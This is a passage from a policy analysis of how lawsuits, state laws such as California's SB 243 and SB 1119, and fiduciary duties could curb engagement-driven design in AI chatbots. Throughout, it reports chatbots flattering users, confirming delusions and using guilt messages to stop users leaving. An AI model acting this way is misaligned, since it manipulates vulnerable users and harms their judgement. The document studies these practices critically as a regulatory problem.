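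Causation may be the hardest obstacle, because a plaintiff normally has to show that the harm probably would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose that 2,000 of an assistant's users would have had a mental health crisis anyway, and an update that makes the assistant more flattering causes another 1,000 crises. If nothing distinguishes one patient from another, the chance that the update caused any given patient's crisis is only one in three, so all 3,000 should lose and the company would pay nothing for the 1,000 crises it caused.

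A chat log in which an assistant repeatedly confirms a delusion is much better evidence of causation than a statistical average, although it still can't show what the person would have done without the assistant. In a consumer protection suit, a state can argue that OpenAI's marketing was likely to mislead a reasonable customer without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

The user's own conduct can also reduce what a company pays. If a jury put 60% of the responsibility on the user, the invented company would pay for at most 40% of the harm, even if every injured person sued. That is below the 62.5% at which it would change its behaviour. Blaming the user is less appropriate when the user is 16 or has delusions. It doesn't apply to Suzanne Adams, though a jury could still blame her son far more than OpenAI.

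Disclaimers are similarly limited because OpenAI's terms don't bind people who never accepted them. Blaming a teenager for trusting an assistant is also awkward for a company that promoted the assistant as an expert.

Even a plaintiff who overcomes all of this can collect only what the company has. A bankrupt company such as Character.ai can't be deterred by the prospect of owing $500 million it could not pay. This problem is less pressing for OpenAI, which Florida values at more than $850 billion, than for small companion apps, whose users may be more attached to them.

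### What the Meta settlement changes

The states have used similar arguments before. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took legal action against Meta over harm to young users, and Meta settled with states in August 2026. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts the settlement at $18 billion. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states' consumer protection approach won $942 million from Meta, but this figure may cover a different case or only part of the money.

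If Levy's figure is right, the settlement shows that claims about engagement and children's safety can cost a company a lot of money. It does not establish that Meta broke the law, and OpenAI can dispute every point that Meta chose to settle. Private claims against social media companies also continue, and in August lawyers in Los Angeles were preparing the second and third test trials from thousands of lawsuits, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*.

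People suing OpenAI have some advantages over those suing social networks. American law protects social networks from many claims over what their users post, whereas ChatGPT writes its own replies. A chatbot's logs also show exactly what it wrote to a person who later came to harm. It is much harder to tell which of the thousands of posts in a social media feed mattered.

Another difference helps OpenAI. Plaintiffs can challenge endless scrolling or late-night notifications without objecting to any particular post, but a chatbot's flattery is both a design choice and the content of its replies. That makes it hard to classify under the distinction the judge in *Garcia* drew between defects and expression. The plaintiffs' best answer may be that sycophancy is a general tendency from training, as OpenAI's own account of its thumbs-up signal suggests, and not an opinion the company wanted to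 express.

The link between use and revenue is also less direct for OpenAI than for Meta, which sells adverts beside the posts that hold people's attention. ChatGPT carried no adverts when Adam Raine died, and its subscribers paid a flat fee. The plaintiffs therefore have to argue that OpenAI benefited through retention, upgrades, training data and its market value. Those benefits are real, but a jury may find them harder to connect to one conversation.

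The eight states that sued in October are home to only about 7% of Americans, and seven of them have Republican attorneys general. But New York and California are leading a separate investigation of OpenAI that covers user engagement, ConsumerAffairs reports in *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. If those two states also sued, OpenAI would face a coalition much more like the one that settled with Meta.

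## Laws and duties aimed at engagement design

Lawsuits like those against OpenAI come after somebody has been hurt, and the plaintiff usually has to prove what caused the harm. A legislature can act earlier by banning certain ways of holding users' attention. California nearly did this in 2025 with SB 243, its companion chatbot law. For seven months the bill contained a rule against designs that increase engagement, but legislators deleted it on 4 September, six days before the Assembly passed the bill.

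### The clause California removed

Senator Steve Padilla's original text of SB 243, from January 2025, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates" in minors or rewarding them at unpredictable intervals, which is how a slot machine keeps people playing. An amendment in late March extended both rules to users of all ages (CalMatters, *SB 243*, 2025).

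The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, explains that the clause was aimed at messages such as "I miss you", which some companion apps send to users who have gone quiet to make them feel guilty and come back. The committee thought this could deepen dependency in lonely people.

| | Introduced, January 2025 | Before the September amendments | Enacted, October 2025 |
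|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and prompts that increase engagement | Restricted for minors | Restricted for all users | No rule |
| Reminders that the chatbot is AI | Periodic | At the start and every three hours | If a reasonable person would be misled; known minors also get one every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break |
| Suicide and self-harm | Annual reports | Annual reports and a safety protocol | Safety protocol, with reports from July 2027 |
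| Sexual material | No rule | No rule | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
| Independent audits | Yes | Yes, with a public summary | No |
| Lawsuits by injured people | No | Yes | Yes |

The legislative record gives no reason for deleting the engagement clause, and hardly anyone seems to have contested the deletion. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final vote, lists the main September amendments without mentioning the deletion. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support for the bill that month. Its four reasons included the lost audits and the new exemptions, but not the deleted engagement clause.

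The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had opposed the clause, arguing that it restricted speech and that the state would therefore need a compelling reason for it and have to write it narrowly. The group doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify limiting what adults could experience.

I think the clause also had a drafting problem. Read literally, "encouraging increased engagement" covers a maths tutor that suggests one more exercise. A court could easily have applied the clause to Chai's reward for longer conversations. But Chai's reward for replies that users didn't retry also brought people back, and a court would have struggled to decide whether that was manipulation or just an improvement to the chatbot.

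### What SB 243 still requires

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated interactions. It exempts some video game characters and smart speakers, as well as bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance.

The law probably covers general assistants. CalMatters (2025) treated ChatGPT as covered, and people don't use ChatGPT only for productivity. Trade groups had asked legislators to exclude general assistants, but the committee refused in July because people were forming intense attachments to them too. It cited the flattering GPT-4o update as evidence of the risk. A company could still argue about what "social needs" means, and a coding agent sold to businesses should fall outside the law.

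SB 243 lets any "person" injured by a violation, not only users, sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. But the law's duties are so narrow that a breach will injure few people other than users. The woman with the cold remedy and her father, for example, would have no claim if her assistant were wrong about ibuprofen.

The law does even less about engagement. It allows a companion app to send an adult messages pleading with her not to leave, provided that the app doesn't mislead her into thinking it is human and has a protocol for suicide and self-harm. The app must remind minors to take a break every three hours, but only if the company knows they are minors. Character.ai's active users averaged about two hours a day, so a user who spent that long in one sitting would not have seen a reminder. New York's 2025 law has similar rules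 on transparency and safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

### Rules that address engagement directly

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the outcome as largely a win for the technology groups that had lobbied on both bills. Newsom promised to work on a new bill for children, and on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill.

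SB 1119 limits children's use of companion chatbots to one hour at a time and two hours a day unless a parent changes the default settings. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the law also requires independent audits and measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. A time limit is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge whether the time was well spent. For the same reason, it applies equally to a student revising for an exam and one who struggles to stop using the chatbot.

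An earlier version defined the harmful conduct itself. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyses the late-June text, which would have given companies until July 2027 to comply. That text defined a reply as sycophantic if it validated a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". Companies would have had to prevent sycophancy strong enough to impair a child's judgement. They would also have had to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needed to return frequently, or asking for gifts.

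The words "or effect" matter because a rule about purpose alone might not have covered OpenAI's April 2025 update. OpenAI doesn't seem to have intended to make its chatbot flatter users. Under a rule about effects, OpenAI's own A/B test could have served as evidence. But this definition doesn't cover flattery that harms people without bringing them back. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a more sycophantic chatbot made people more confident in their decisions but no more eager to use it again.

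Washington's House Bill 2225, passed in 2026 and due to take effect in January 2027, lists techniques that companion chatbots may not use on minors, including excessive praise meant to prolong use and simulated loneliness or guilt when a user tries to leave. Simulated loneliness or guilt describes many of the goodbye messages that De Freitas and colleagues collected. It fits the most effective tactic they found less well, because a companion that mentions "one more thing" isn't pretending to be sad. The state enforces the law through its consumer protection act.

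China has proposed rules that would protect adults as well. Its internet regulator published draft measures on human-like AI services in December 2025. They would forbid companies from designing these services with the goal of addicting users or replacing social contact. Companies would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and let them leave an emotional companion without obstruction. The rule about leaving looks the most practical to enforce, since an inspector can test it by trying to end a conversation, whereas a company can hide a goal of addiction by keeping it out of its written plans.

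The European Union's planned Digital Fairness Act would address addictive design and manipulative interfaces across consumer services. It was not yet law in December 2026. Its usefulness for regulating AI assistants would depend on whether the final wording covers what a chatbot writes as well as the buttons around the conversation.

### Treating developers like trustees

Legislators who list forbidden techniques will always have to catch up with companies that invent new ones. They could instead impose a fiduciary duty, a general duty to put users' interests first, like the one a trustee owes to the person whose money she manages. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* argues that developers of assistants already have a moral duty of this kind, and works out what it would require.

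The argument starts from the developer's control over how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. Users can't inspect the assistant's training or verify whose interests it serves. This power alone doesn't make the developer a trustee, since employers also have power over their staff without being their trustees. The developer must also have undertaken to act for the user, and the user must reasonably rely on that undertaking.

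According to the paper, developers make this undertaking through design. They present an assistant built for advice or companionship as attentive to the user and invite her to confide in it. As she tells it more and adjusts it to her needs, she comes to depend on the developer's judgement. The developer can't then use its terms of service to escape responsibility for the reliance it cultivated. In the paper's view, a general assistant used for months meets the test through ordinary use, although a companion app would have to do more to fulfil its duties.

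Holding a company to a trustee's duties seems right when its assistant remembers a user's divorce and asks how she is coping. It is a little harder to justify when she uses the assistant mainly to convert recipes, and a friendly tone doesn't usually give a seller those duties.

The paper divides the obligation into four duties:

- **Loyalty.** The developer must not let its interest in engagement shape the assistant at the user's expense.
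- **Care.** It must look for harms that users can't see for themselves, such as a delusion that grows over months.
- **Candour.** It must not let the assistant promise a relationship that the company won't maintain, and must give notice of important changes.
- **Good faith.** It must change the assistant only for purposes that users could reasonably expect.

The duty of loyalty applies most directly to business models. A trustee who puts a client's money into her own company breaches her duty even if the investment does well, because her judgement was compromised. Similarly, a developer could breach its duty before anyone was harmed. In the invented example at the start, the developer couldn't defend the overconfident assistant by arguing that the $80 of harm was hard to prove.

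In the paper's view, only some measures of popularity are objectionable. Loyalty requires a company to train on signs that users actually benefited. Relying on satisfaction scores, which are an imperfect guide to benefit, is at first a failure of care. It becomes disloyal if the company knows about the problem and leaves it because fixing it would reduce engagement. Targets tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start. On this view, OpenAI's reliance on thumbs-up clicks in April 2025 looks like carelessness, while its later target for daily users is closer to a conflict of interest.

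A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if she can. Otherwise she must keep it from influencing her judgement, and if that fails, she must stop the activity. Separate teams for retention and training are meant to prevent that influence. The paper admits that this is harder for AI than for financial advice, because an adviser's commission is distinct from the advice, whereas an assistant trained on engagement has the conflict built into its answers.

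### Privacy, paternalism and shareholders

The duty of care conflicts with privacy, since a company can detect slow harms only by monitoring many conversations. The paper acknowledges that monitoring gives the developer more power over users. The paper would let a company choose a system it can't monitor if the aim is really to protect privacy, but not if the aim is to avoid finding out about harm. Somebody would have to judge the company's motives, so the paper proposes that companies document their reasons and submit them to independent review. Having an AI rather than researchers read the chats, as Anthropic did in its study of Claude users, partly resolves the conflict.

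Paternalism is a harder problem for anyone who wants less overreliance. The paper describes a developer that makes its assistant push back more, expects to lose engagement, and announces the change with its reasons. The developer is loyal, careful and candid, yet it may still breach good faith by imposing its own idea of what is good for users on people who had chosen something else. Trust dampening is this sort of change. Under the paper's proposal, it would need a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that lets users decide. Changes needed for safety or to comply with the law are exempt, provided that safety isn't a pretext.

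Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, avoid much of the problem by asking only for an optional mode. Companies would train and evaluate it on later outcomes, such as whether users regretted a decision or made progress towards a goal. Users could choose whether the assistant carried out requests, thought with them or challenged them, and could overrule its objections. However, the people who most need to be challenged may never turn the mode on. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between three assistants, more than half picked the sycophantic one.

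The fiduciary paper cites Khan and Pozen, legal scholars who criticised an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries. They objected partly because a duty to users would create a structural conflict with the loyalty that directors normally owe to the company and its shareholders. If a more flattering assistant earns $50 more per subscriber, directors who turn it down are giving up money that shareholders might have had.

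This objection is strong against a voluntary duty but weaker against a legal one. Directors can't lawfully have the company break the law to make money, and investor-owned firms already manage other people's savings under strict duties to their clients. But a legal duty wouldn't stop executives from wanting the $50, and someone would have to enforce the duty across hundreds of millions of users. Khan and Pozen also worried that the fiduciary label might displace stronger measures. The paper offers its proposal as a complement to regulation. It describes how companies should organise themselves but doesn't set out a legal remedy for users.

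### Who approves a model, and what they are paid for

Georgetown Law (2025) followed its brief on the GPT-4o update with 17 proposals that November. One would separate revenue optimisation from decisions about model safety, and another would ensure that executive pay doesn't reward sycophantic design that raises retention at the expense of safety. Related proposals would tie staff and executive performance measures to safety and require companies to publish who authorised each release. Georgetown Law doubts that companies will adopt these proposals voluntarily, since they may conflict with how the companies make money, and hopes that policymakers will take them up.

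A separate safety team would have helped in April 2025 only if it could have blocked OpenAI's update, which the company released despite its testers' doubts. The team would also need its own evidence, such as tests for sycophancy or interviews with users months later, because a team that judged models by thumbs-up clicks would have made the same mistake.

The proposal on pay is harder to carry out than it looks, because executives often own shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive holds $20 million of stock and a more flattering model raises the company's value by 1%. She gains $200,000 even if her bonus doesn't depend on retention. Paying part of the bonus years later, and cutting it if serious harm has emerged, would do more to offset this, but only for harms that somebody discovers.

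### Which revenue each remedy affects

| Remedy | Subscriptions | Adverts | Metered work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 as enacted | Little effect on retention | No direct limit | Exempts most business tools |
| SB 1119 | Limits children's time and emotional reliance | Leaves less time for adverts to children | Exempts most business tools |
| Fiduciary duty | Restricts training for retention | Restricts steering users towards advertisers | Weaker, since business buyers can protect themselves better |
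| Georgetown's proposals | Remove retention from safety decisions and bonuses | Would need to cover advertising targets too | Would need to cover targets for token sales too |

Time limits, like ChatGPT's break reminders, cost a subscription business little, which may have made it easier for OpenAI to support SB 1119. A company that shows adverts to children loses some advertising space. The limits may hardly affect apps that rely on small purchases, since users of one such app, Maoxiang, average far less than two hours a day.

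Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing also rewards continued interaction when less of it would be better. These remedies do little about that for businesses. A company that sells coding agents can comply with SB 243 and SB 1119 while its customers stop reading the code the agents write. Even a fiduciary duty of loyalty would be owed to the customer, who may be happy to save $33 on a review when someone else would suffer from a missed bug.

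A duty of loyalty to the user could make things worse for other people. An assistant required to serve its user's interests might help her win a quarrel she ought to lose, or polish a misleading letter to her tenant. Anderson and colleagues want developers to add constraints against harming others, which a duty owed only to users wouldn't require. The rule that lawyers must check what they sign is closer to what third parties need, because it protects the court and the opponent regardless of how the lawyer paid for the software. However, the rule doesn't bind the software's seller.
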